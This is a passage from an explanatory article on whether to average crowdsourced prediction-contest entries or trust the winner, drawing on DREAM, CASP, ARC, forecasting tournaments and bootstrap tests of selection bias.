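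| Entries averaged | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.5, clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.73 | 1.81 |
| 15 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 2.35 | 2.30 |

The results for therapy response and remission resemble the second column, where averaging a few entries beats the winner but averaging all of them does not. The results for survival resemble the last column. One team won both the remission and survival contests, but it led on both measures for survival and only one for remission, which may be why averaging still helped for remission. The challenge did not use squared error, so the table can explain only the general pattern of its results.

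Besides adding noise, some of the weakest entries probably pulled the combined answer in the wrong direction. The last-place entry for therapy response scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing, so its answers tended to cancel correct ones from other entries. In DREAM5, by contrast, adding the five worst lists hardly changed the combined score.

The organisers ranked the entries and scored the averages on the same patients, so the winning averages depended on hindsight, as did the top-percentage averages in M6. The average of all entries needed no hindsight, but it scored worse than the winning entry in all three contests.

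### Small crowds chosen on past results

Choosing members fairly requires ranking them on earlier questions and testing the combination on later ones. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an early draft by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, gives an example of how picking a single person this way can fail. The economist Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate of about 50 forecasters in a Wall Street Journal survey for the second half of 2005. His forecasts for the next six months ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

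Mannes and his co-authors tested a compromise in which they averaged the estimates of only the few people with the best records. They used 40 sets of estimates from laboratory experiments, with nearly 1,400 participants, and about 28,000 forecasts of six US economic indicators by professional economists. Before each question, they ranked people either on the previous question alone or on their whole record. The table gives errors as a fraction of the average panel member's error, and the row for small crowds averages the results for groups of two to ten.

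| | Experiments, latest score | Experiments, whole record | Economists, latest score | Economists, whole record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked person | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Small crowd | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Everyone | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Small crowds clearly beat the highest-ranked person in every column, but whether they beat the average of everyone depended on the data. In the experiments, when only the latest score was available, small crowds needed five people to match the full average, and none beat it. When the whole record was available, groups of seven beat it. Among the economists, the three with the best latest scores were enough to beat the full average.

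The difference probably arose because the economists had more errors in common. Averaging all their forecasts reduced the error by only 21%, compared with 37% in the experiments, so leaving out most of the forecasts did less harm.

Even when a small crowd beats the average of everyone, it may not do so by much. In another of the draft's studies, 80 students chose among 11 economists over 24 forecasts of a US interest rate. Always averaging all 11 would have given a typical error of 0.48 percentage points. Always averaging the two economists with the most accurate latest forecasts would have given 0.51, the top three 0.47 and the top six 0.46. Only 16 students did better than averaging everyone. Students who were free to pick a group most often picked two economists, which was too few.

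A much larger gain came from the final season of the tournament that the Good Judgment Project had won. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared, on the same 136 questions, small groups of elite forecasters who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season with groups more than three times as large. The paper's Brier scores range from 0 to 2, twice the scale used earlier.

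The combined forecast of 139 elite forecasters who gave probabilities and worked in teams had an error score of 0.156, compared with 0.203 for 430 others who worked the same way. Two other groups traded in prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the combined forecast. The 122 elite traders had an error score of 0.173, compared with 0.215 for the 404 others. Across both systems, the elite groups' error was about 21% lower.

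Choosing the forecasters mattered more than choosing the formula. The formula for the larger teams gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one, used only recent forecasts and pushed the result towards 0 or 1. It improved their score to 0.203, from 0.228 for a simple average. A simple average of the elite forecasters scored 0.166. When Atanasov and colleagues kept only two of the ten elite teams, with 24 to 28 people, the average score was 0.176, still much better than the larger crowd's.

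The difference may have causes other than past accuracy. About 62% of the ordinary forecasters were new that season, so the comparison was partly between veterans and beginners. The elite forecasters could also attend special workshops. Teamwork among the elite cannot explain the whole difference, because the market traders worked alone and showed a similar difference.

### When to include everyone

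Even in the Good Judgment Project, which had more than 100 questions a season, rankings changed a lot from one season to the next. The correlation between rankings in consecutive seasons was 0.38 among ordinary forecasters who gave probabilities and 0.20 among market traders. An organiser with one short leaderboard usually knows much less about which entrants are skilled.

Suppose ten of twenty unbiased entries are good, with a mean squared error of 1, and the other ten are poor, with a mean squared error of 4. The organiser can average all twenty or choose the five that look best.

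| Entries averaged | Uncorrelated errors | Error correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Five good | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Four good, one poor | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Three good, two poor | 0.44 | 1.20 |

If the entries' errors are uncorrelated, averaging all the entries is better than averaging five that are certain to be good, because the larger group cancels much more error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, extra entries cancel little error, and averaging five chosen entries is better, but only if at least four of them are good. Selection is therefore most useful when the entries share much of their error and the organiser has enough past scores to tell good entries from poor ones.

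### Diversity and ability

Some researchers argue that a group should not consist of the ablest people. The best-known version of this argument comes from the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers* (2004). In their simulation, agents look for the highest of many random values arranged in a circle. Each agent has its own short list of step sizes. From its current position, it tries each step, moves whenever it finds a higher value and stops when no step leads to one. In a team, the next agent starts where the last one stopped. Teams of randomly chosen agents ended at higher values, on average, than teams of the agents that did best alone.

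The best solvers tend to use similar steps, so they get stuck in the same places. Suppose solver A finds the best answer from eight of ten starting points, and solver B finds it from only four, including the two where A fails. Adding B to A then gives the best answer from all ten starting points, which adding a second copy of A would not do.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently large team drawn at random from a large enough pool of agents will outperform an equally large team of the best individuals. The theorem assumes that no agent always finds the best answer alone, that no agent ever makes a solution worse, and that some agent can improve any solution other than the best. The pool can contain many copies of the same agent.

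The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has little content. In a large enough pool, the best individuals are all copies of one agent, so the "able" team is no better than one member. The random team contains every kind of agent, and the assumptions already imply that it will find the best answer. She also argued that the simulation showed the benefit of randomness, not diversity. Romaniega's criticism of Page, mentioned earlier, continues this argument.

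The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that variety in the agents' methods, not the random draw, explains the success of the simulated teams. This answers the objection to the simulation, but the theorem still depends just as much on its assumptions. That year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result also depends on the problem. When they made the values less random, so that nearby points had similar values, teams of the best agents could do better.

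Hong and Page's theorem and simulation have limited bearing on averaging entries. Their agents can recognise a better solution when they find one, so a weak member may fail to help but can never do harm. In an average, a bad answer always counts, because nobody yet knows which answers are bad. The contest to build a joint income model was closer to their setting, since the organisers checked each change on hidden data before accepting it. When averaging, too, the best entries are often alike, as the two leaders in DREAM3 were, and then a weaker entry with different errors can be worth more than another strong one.

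### Optimal weights

Instead of simply including or excluding entries, an organiser can give them different weights. The usual starting point is a 1969 paper by John Bates and Clive Granger, who worked out the weights that minimise the error variance of two combined forecasts. Let both entries be unbiased, let the worse one's typical error be r times the better one's, and let their error correlation be ρ. With weights that add up to 1, the better entry should have the weight

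w = (r² − ρr) / (1 + r² − 2ρr)

The table gives the mean squared error of each combination if the better entry alone has 1.

| r | ρ | Best weight for the better entry | Error with best weights | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.75 |

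For more than two entries, the formula uses the covariance matrix Σ, a table with the error variance of every entry and the covariance of every pair. *Forecast combinations* shows that the best weights are proportional to the row sums of the inverse of Σ. These weights play the same role for numerical predictions as the logarithmic weights do for votes, but they also account for correlation.

In practice, these weights often do worse than equal ones, although in theory they never can. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. The standard explanation is that the variances and correlations have to be estimated from past data, and the estimates contain mistakes. The weights are especially sensitive to these mistakes when entries are highly correlated. If ρ is 0.9, changing the estimated r from 1.0 to 1.2 moves the better entry's weight from 0.50 to 1.29. With uncorrelated errors,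 the same change moves it only from 0.50 to 0.59.

### How much better weights can gain

This explanation works only if the possible gain from better weights is too small to outweigh the estimation error. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, therefore calculated how large the gain is likely to be. Estimating weights for m forecasts from T past outcomes raises the expected squared error by a fraction of about (m − 1)/T, even if the data are stable. For seven forecasts and 100 past outcomes, that is 6%, and better weights have to gain more than that to be worth estimating.

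One study based its assumptions on professional economists' forecasts of US growth, whose errors were similar in size and positively correlated. It then drew random correlations for groups of equally accurate forecasters, keeping only cases where no correlation or optimal weight was negative. In the vast majority of these cases, the simple average had less than 5% more error than the optimal combination. With seven forecasts, nearly all the gains from optimal weighting were smaller than the error added by estimating the weights from 100 outcomes, and about 90% were smaller than the error added with 200.

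The results were similar for the economists' actual forecasts. Elliott and Liao formed 6,648 groups of three economists who had all forecast more than 40 of the same periods. On data not used to estimate the weights, the simple average beat the weighted average in about half of the groups, even though only two weights had to be estimated, since the third follows from the other two.

The simple average falls furthest short of the best combination when some forecasts have uncorrelated errors and the rest are nearly copies of one another. The best combination then gives the near-copies no weight and averages the others equally. This suggests trying different subsets of forecasts and using the average of the subset that did best in the past.

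The table shows how well this worked in simulations with eight forecasts and 100 past outcomes. The figures are mean squared errors on new data, and 1.00 of each is noise that no forecast could predict.

| Errors of the eight forecasts | Simple average | Estimated weights | Best past subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two uncorrelated, six near-copies | 1.74 | 1.61 | 1.53 |
| Seven uncorrelated, one slightly correlated with them | 1.16 | 1.23 | 1.21 |
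| Random correlations | 1.41 | 1.49 | 1.45 |

Dropping forecasts helped a lot when most of them were near-copies. Otherwise, searching for which ones to drop made the combined forecast slightly less accurate, though estimating all the weights did more harm. A cautious organiser might therefore drop entries only for a reason visible without the scores, such as being built from the same notebook, or because they did badly on many past questions.

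The small gains depend on the forecasts being about equally accurate, which the leukaemia entries clearly were not, and on excluding cases where the optimal weights are negative. When Elliott and Liao allowed negative weights, estimated weights often beat the simple average, even with only 100 past outcomes.

Another option is shrinkage, which moves the estimated weights part of the way towards equal weights. In the simulations with random correlations, it did about as well as the simple average. With six near-copies, it scored 1.70, slightly better than the simple average but much worse than choosing a subset.

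### Learning weights from held-out cases

Stacking means training a second model to combine the answers of the entries. The second model needs cases with known answers that the entries did not learn from. A team's program may have memorised the answers to its training cases, so an organiser who judged it on those cases would give it far too much weight.

Stanescu, Ahsen and colleagues, in *Crowdsourced ensembles for the DREAM Respiratory Viral Challenge*, solve this with leave-one-out predictions. In outline, the method works as follows:

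1. Each team trains its model on all the training cases except one, predicts the missing case, and repeats this for every case.
2. The organiser uses these predictions, together with the true answers, to train a rule that combines the teams.
3. The organiser applies the rule to the teams' predictions for the test set.

To check the rule, the organiser has to leave out cases in the second step too. Stacking also assumes that the test cases resemble the training cases and that the teams left each case out of training before predicting it.

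An earlier DREAM challenge was on how patients with rheumatoid arthritis respond to a type of drug. Stanescu and colleagues report that combinations trained with known answers generally improved on the teams' models, but those built without answers scored lower than individual teams' models.

The number of cases limits how well weights can be learned. If the leukaemia organisers had used all 191 training patients to estimate a separate weight for each of the 31 therapy entries, the formula (m − 1)/T suggests that estimating the weights would have added about 16% to the error. This is only a rough guide because the formula applies to squared error, but it shows why an organiser with few cases should learn a simpler rule, such as one weight for each group of similar entries.

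### Estimating accuracy without answers

If no answers are available, the organiser can try to infer each entry's accuracy from how the entries agree. Two accurate entries will agree because both are close to the truth, while one made by guessing won't agree with the others. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (Ahsen, Vogel and Stolovitzky, 2018) presents a method based on this idea, called SUMMA, for questions with two possible answers. The organisers of the drug-pair challenge had used the Spectral Meta-Learner, which works on yes-or-no answers, and SUMMA extends it to ranked lists.

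SUMMA measures an entry's accuracy by Δ, the difference between the average ranks it gives to negative and positive cases. For N cases, Δ/N + 0.5 is the AUROC. If a fraction q of the cases are positive and two entries' errors are independent given the right answer, the covariance of their ranks is

q(1 − q) × Δ₁ × Δ₂

Suppose three entries have covariances, leaving out the constant q(1 − q), of 6 for the first and second, 3 for the first and third, and 2 for the second and third. The square of Δ₁ is 6 × 3 / 2 = 9, so the three accuracies are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. SUMMA uses these accuracies to weight the ranks. With more entries, it finds the accuracies that best fit all the covariances. As with principal component analysis, the organiser must also assume that most entries are better than guessing.

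Shared mistakes can badly distort this calculation. If the second and third entries use the same faulty data and this raises their covariance from 2 to 8, the estimated accuracies become 1.5, 4 and 2, so the best entry gets the smallest weight. Ahsen and colleagues expect entries in challenges such as DREAM to be nearly independent because participants develop their own methods, but the correlated errors described earlier make that doubtful.

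In a simulation with 30 independent entries, SUMMA beat the best single entry and reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for the average rank. Results were more mixed with about twenty standard programs trained on the same real data, where SUMMA came first or joint first on three of six datasets. When SUMMA combined ten randomly chosen programs, it beat the average rank in 99% of trials on one dataset and 68% on another.

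SUMMA's predecessor only roughly equalled the best team in the drug-pair challenge. Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026) tested SUMMA itself more recently in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches*, though with their own models instead of challenge entries. The models had to pick out unusual particle collisions in seven simulated scenarios without having been trained on examples of those collisions.

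The combinations rarely beat the best single model in a given scenario, but their rankings varied much less from one scenario to the next. SUMMA and the average rank both performed well and were among the steadiest methods, and neither was consistently ahead of the other. Two related methods that also estimate accuracy without answers ranked worst on average when Alves and colleagues used models trained on ordinary collisions. The average rank is therefore the safer default for an organiser with no answers, and it requires no assumption about whose errors are independent.

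## When to use the best entry instead, and how to test the choice

An organiser should use a single entry instead of a combination if that entry is far more accurate than the rest. They also shouldn't average or vote if someone can check which answers are correct. In most other contests, the winner and the combination have similar final scores. Luck and hindsight affect both scores, so the scores alone can't show which is better.

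### An entry far ahead of the rest

Since 1994, research groups have competed every two years in CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. They predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins before the measured shapes become public. One of the main scores, GDT-TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one.

At CASP14 in 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold2 had a median score of 92.4. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, it usually scored above 80 even on the hardest proteins, where the best predictions from other groups scored below 60. CASP also ranks groups by z-scores, the number of standard deviations a prediction is above the average. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* gives AlphaFold2 a total z-score of 244.0, compared with 92.1 for the next best of the 145 other entries.

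Combining could hardly have helped here. The earlier condition for two entries shows why, although it is only a rough guide because GDT-TS is not a squared error. If the runner-up's errors are three times as large as the leader's and uncorrelated with them, the simple average has 2.5 times the leader's mean squared error. The best weighted average would give the leader 90% of the weight, and its mean squared error would be only 10% lower than the leader's. If the correlation were one third, the best weight for the runner-up would be zero.

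A large lead justifies using one entry only if the lead will last. AlphaFold2 led on many different proteins, so luck is an implausible explanation. Its developers also tested it on structures that became public after its training data's cutoff date, and *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* reports that its accuracy carried over to them. The winner of the leukaemia survival contest also beat every average, but the contest tested it on only one small group of patients.

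The lead shrank in later rounds because everyone could use the program. In *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that the winning strategies at CASP15 in 2022 all built on AlphaFold2. They found that no single group stood out at CASP16 in 2024. Three entries from one laboratory did consistently better than the others, but nearly all groups produced good models on most targets, and the differences were minimal. Each group came within half a point of the best model on only about 20% of the targets.

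DeepMind's newer AlphaFold3 did not dominate that round either. *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* places the AlphaFold3 public server in the top 20% of entries overall, but only in the top 30 to 40% on hard targets. It also warns that z-scores highlight minor differences that may matter little in normal use.

Somebody who needed a protein structure in 2020 should have used AlphaFold2 alone. By 2024 there was much less reason to rely on one group, but an average of the groups might not have done much better. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, 2025) reports that the large majority of methods at CASP16 incorporated some version of AlphaFold, so they probably shared many of its errors.

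The organisers saw signs of a plateau in the CASP16 results. They therefore focused CASP17 in 2026 on problems where deep learning still does badly, such as how antibodies bind to their targets (CASP, 2026). In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, 毛 and 杨 (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, estimates the quality of the structures they produce and submits the most promising. Like the combinations in M4, it is one team's entry and doesn't combine different teams' work.

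EnsembleFold selects one structure instead of averaging several, which makes sense because the average of two plausible shapes can be physically impossible. But selection works only if the system can recognise the best candidate. To test this, the CASP16 organisers gave groups about 8,000 candidate structures for most targets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that most groups are still weak at ranking models. The CASP15 assessors had already compared groups by how often the model they ranked first was the best of the five they could submit. They did so because, as *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* points out, users are likely to pay most attention to the top-ranked prediction.

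### When someone can check the answers

In some contests, the organiser can check whether an answer is correct without knowing the correct answer beforehand. A computer can run a program on test inputs or verify each step of a proof written in a formal language. Averaging two programs or two proofs is meaningless, and a vote is unnecessary because the organiser can check every team's answer and keep one that passes, even if only the weakest team found it.

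The value of such a pool depends on how many problems at least one team can solve. If ten teams each solve 20% of the problems and succeed independently, 89% of the problems will have a correct answer from at least one team. A rule that required more than half the teams to agree would get less than 1% right. Choosing the most common answer could do much better if wrong answers rarely coincide, but it would still miss most problems that only one team solved.

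A 2020 contest shows how different these measures can be. Its puzzles were later used in the ARC Prize. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the contestant must apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 913 teams took part. The organisers scored them on 100 hidden puzzles.

| Measure | Share of hidden puzzles |
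|---|---|
| Best single entry | 20% |
| Combination of the two winning programs | About 31% |
| Solved by at least one team | 49% |

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes the 49% figure both as the share of puzzles that at least one team solved and as a score that one could achieve by combining all the entries. Combining them would reach that score only with a method that picks the right answer whenever any team has it. A vote between the submitted grids could not have scored more than 49% and would probably have scored much less, since a solution from one team would have had to compete with wrong answers from hundreds of others.

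*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) reports 31% as the score of an actual combination, a large improvement on 20%. If the combination used only the two programs' original answers, the second program must have solved about 11 puzzles that the winner missed.

Guessing can inflate the share solved by at least one team on multiple-choice questions, but not here, because even a three-by-three grid with ten possible colours can be filled in a billion ways. The 49% are therefore puzzles that at least one team's program could solve, although teams may have partly fitted their programs to the hidden puzzles, since the leaderboard used the same ones.

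The puzzles do offer a partial check, because the right rule must reproduce all the example pairs. Both winning programs searched for sequences of grid operations that did so. But several rules can fit the same examples. Using numbers instead of grids, if the only example turns 2 into 4, then adding 2, doubling and squaring all fit. Given 5, they produce 7, 10 and 25. A second example that turns 3 into 9 would leave only squaring. Contestants in 2024 could submit two answers for each test grid, which gives a combination some protection against choosing the wrong rule.

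By 2024, the leading teams were combining programs that search for a rule with neural networks that predict the answer grid directly. Chollet and colleagues report that the two approaches solve noticeably different puzzles. The best entries using only one approach scored about 40%, while the winner, which used both, scored 53.5%. A team using both can submit the program's answer if the program reproduces all the examples, and the network's answer otherwise.

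AI has since made this history largely obsolete as a guide to how hard the puzzles are. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 contest scored 24% on a harder set called ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The contest winner was a small model that cost $0.20 per puzzle, so the two did not have equal budgets. Still, when one model solves nearly every puzzle, a pool of weaker entries can add little.

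### Why the winner may not be the best

Most contests have neither a dominant entry nor a way to check answers, so the organiser has to compare scores, and the winner's score is partly luck. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament in which 300 contestants gave probabilities for 100 yes-or-no events. Each contestant missed the true probabilities by a fixed amount, up or down at random. This error rose evenly from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best contestants never won.

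The best contestants give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score. Less accurate contestants differ more from one another. Most of them do worse than the best, but there are so many that a few will do better by luck, because their errors happen to be mostly in the direction of what actually occurs.

Aldous gives a case where each of 100 events has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster answers 50% each time and has a total squared error of exactly 25. Someone who answers 40% or 60% at random has an expected total of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. In a field of a hundred such rivals, at least one is very likely to beat the perfect forecaster.

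More questions reduce the role of luck. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that a forecaster who is always off by 10 percentage points has about a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, but only about 2% over 400.

The paradox is strongest when some contestants are almost perfect. When Aldous made even the best contestant miss by 15 points, more accurate contestants won more often, though the winner was still less likely to be among the very best than one might expect. He also warns that his simulated contestants err independently. Real contestants often misjudge the same event in the same direction, which leaves less room for lucky exceptions. Luck also matters less when the answer is a fixed fact, such as the shape of a protein, rather than the outcome of a chance event. For fixed facts, luck comes mainly from which cases are in the test set.

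### How selection flatters both sides

The winner's score will usually overstate its accuracy, even if no other entry is more accurate. The same is true of a combination whose members the organiser chose by their test scores. The table gives approximate results for 20 equally accurate entries with normally distributed errors, an error correlation of 0.5 and an expected mean squared error of 1. The organiser ranks them on 100 test cases and averages the top k.

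| Entries averaged | Expected error on the same 100 cases | Expected error on new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the winner) | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The ranking here is pure luck, but the winner's error appears 23% lower than it really is. The averages of the top few entries also look too good. Someone who chose k from the middle column would average ten entries, although averaging all twenty is better on new cases. Only the average of all the entries gets a fair score, because the organiser used no scores to choose it.

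Hindsight can therefore favour the best single entry instead of the combination. The winner is picked after the scores are known, which can make it look better than it is, while an average of every entry involves no such choice. If that average still beats the winner, as it did in DREAM5's overall score, the evidence for combining is stronger than the margin suggests.

When one entry is clearly best and the organiser tries several combinations, luck may account for much of the best-looking combination's score but little of the winner's. Suppose five combinations are each worse than the winner by half the standard deviation of the chance difference in scores. Each still has a 31% chance of finishing ahead. If those chances were independent, at least one combination would beat the winner 84% of the time. The real figure would be lower because chance tends to raise or lower the scores of combinations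 with shared members together, but an organiser can try far more than five combinations, which would raise it.

Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues demonstrated this kind of selection in *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (2016). They took brain-scan measurements from an Alzheimer's challenge and shuffled the memory and thinking scores that entrants had to predict, so that no measurement could help predict them. They made a separate prediction from each of 300 measurements, ranked the predictions by leaderboard score and built a new model from the k measurements that ranked highest. As k rose from 1 to 30, the error on the leaderboard cases fell, but the error on a separate final set rose. They used a regression instead of averaging teams' entries, but choosing by score carries the same danger in both cases.

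Contest organisers can limit how much entrants learn from the leaderboard. One method, called the Ladder, shows a team a new score only if it is significantly better than the team's previous best. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that a determined entrant could still exploit the Ladder when the leaderboard used few cases, and proposed reporting the average score over random resamples of the cases instead of the exact score. Even with these methods, both combinations and single entries still need to be tested on a separate final set of cases.

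### A fair test

A comparison of the single entry and the combination is fair when both have the same information and are tested on cases that were not used to choose them.

1. Before looking at the final scores, fix the combining rule, including the number of entries and their weights. If the choice requires scores, use an earlier round or separate cases.
2. Choose the single entry on those same cases.
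3. Score both on the test cases and record the difference for each case.
4. Resample the test cases many times and see how often the combination stays ahead.
5. Report every value of k and every other rule tried, including those that lost.
6. Apply both choices, unchanged, to new data.

An organiser who only wants to know whether the combination would have won the contest can skip the second step and compare the combination with the actual winner.

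If there are no separate cases, the organiser can split the test set at random, rank the entries on one half, and compare the top entry with the top-k average on the other. Repeating this with many splits makes the result less dependent on any one of them. Contests with several rounds can use time instead. M6 had twelve rounds, so Makridakis and colleagues could have chosen the best teams on the first six and tested their average on the last six, instead of ranking the teams by their final scores. Most of the earlier M competitions had only one evaluation period, which does not allow this.

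Recording the difference for each case matters because entries tend to do badly on the same cases. Suppose the squared errors of the winner and the combination each have a standard deviation of 1 across 100 cases, with a correlation of 0.9, and the combination's average is 0.1 lower. Treating the two sets of errors as independent gives a standard error of 0.14 for the difference in averages, so a lead of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Using the paired differences reduces the standard error to 0.045, and the lead is then more than twice the standard error.

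The usual way to resample is the bootstrap. From 100 test cases, one draws 100 at random with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. One then scores both entries on this new set and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. If the combination wins in 97% of the sets, its lead does not depend on a few cases. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* compares pairs of groups this way, using bootstrap samples of the targets.

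A bootstrap should keep together cases that were affected by the same chance events. The 100 assets in one M6 round were all exposed to the same month of market movements, so the bootstrap should draw whole rounds, which leaves twelve pieces of evidence rather than 1,200. In a medical contest with several images per patient, the bootstrap should draw patients rather than individual images.

For yes-or-no forecasts scored by squared error, MacKay gives a quick check that needs no resampling. If two forecasters' probabilities typically differ by δ (the root mean square of their differences) and there are N independent questions, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of at most

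δ / √N

With δ = 0.1 and 100 questions, this is 0.01, so a lead of more than 0.02 is unlikely to be luck. If the combination resembles the winner more closely, so that δ is only 0.05, a lead of 0.01 is enough. An organiser can calculate these limits before any event has happened, because they do not depend on the outcomes.

MacKay applied a version of this rule to a contest on the 2010 football World Cup, in which members of a mathematics department gave probabilities for 64 matches. He had won by 0.002, far less than the 0.02 he considers convincing, and concludes he probably got lucky. The rule also assumes that the two forecasters were chosen in advance, so the winner of a large field needs a bigger lead to be convincing.

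Neither the formula nor the bootstrap corrects for choosing entries on the same test cases used to compare them. If an organiser picked the top three entries because they suited these test cases, those entries will also suit most resamples of the cases. To correct for this, the organiser has to either repeat the ranking within each resample and compare the choices on the cases left out, or use new data.

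### Testing one published claim

The leukaemia challenge is a good test case because its organisers reported detailed results. *A Crowdsourcing Approach to Developing and Assessing Prediction Algorithms for AML Prognosis* reports that, for response to therapy, the average of the top three entries beat the winner by 0.04.

| Part of the test | Result |
|---|---|
| Chose the rule beforehand or on separate cases | Fails |
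| Resampled the test cases | Passes for the ranking of teams, not for the combination's lead |
| Reported all values of k | Passes |
| Confirmed the result on new data | Fails |

The winning average depended on hindsight, and the test patients were not entirely new to the teams. Each week for twelve weeks, teams were scored on a random sample of about three quarters of the 100 test patients, and the 74 patients used for the final scores came from the same 100. Changing the sample each week made it harder to fit entries to particular patients, but did not rule it out.

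The lead is also small for a test of this size. If the score were the share of correct predictions, the 0.04 lead would be about three of the 74 patients, and a score of 0.79 would have a standard error of almost 0.05. But the actual score combines two other measures, and the comparison is paired, so these figures are only a rough guide.

The organisers checked how stable the team ranking was by scoring every entry on 1,000 random subsets of 60 of the 74 patients. They found that the winner's scores overlapped with any other team's by at most 13.7%. This makes the winner's lead look safer than it is. Any two subsets share at least 46 patients, so for an average score, the spread between subsets is only about half the spread between separate groups of 74 patients. The test also compared teams with each other, so it does not show how often the top-three average would have beaten the winner.

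The challenge's organisers reported their results openly. They plotted the score for every k, the number of entries averaged, so readers can see that averages of up to five entries beat the best single entry. They also reported the survival contest, where no average beat the best single entry.

The result is therefore a good reason to try averaging the top three entries, but weak evidence that this average is better than the winning entry. The organisers could strengthen the evidence without collecting more data by ranking the 31 entries on half of the patients, comparing the top entry with the average of the top three on the other half, and repeating this for many random splits. A final test would need patients from outside the challenge, as in the DeepISLES study.
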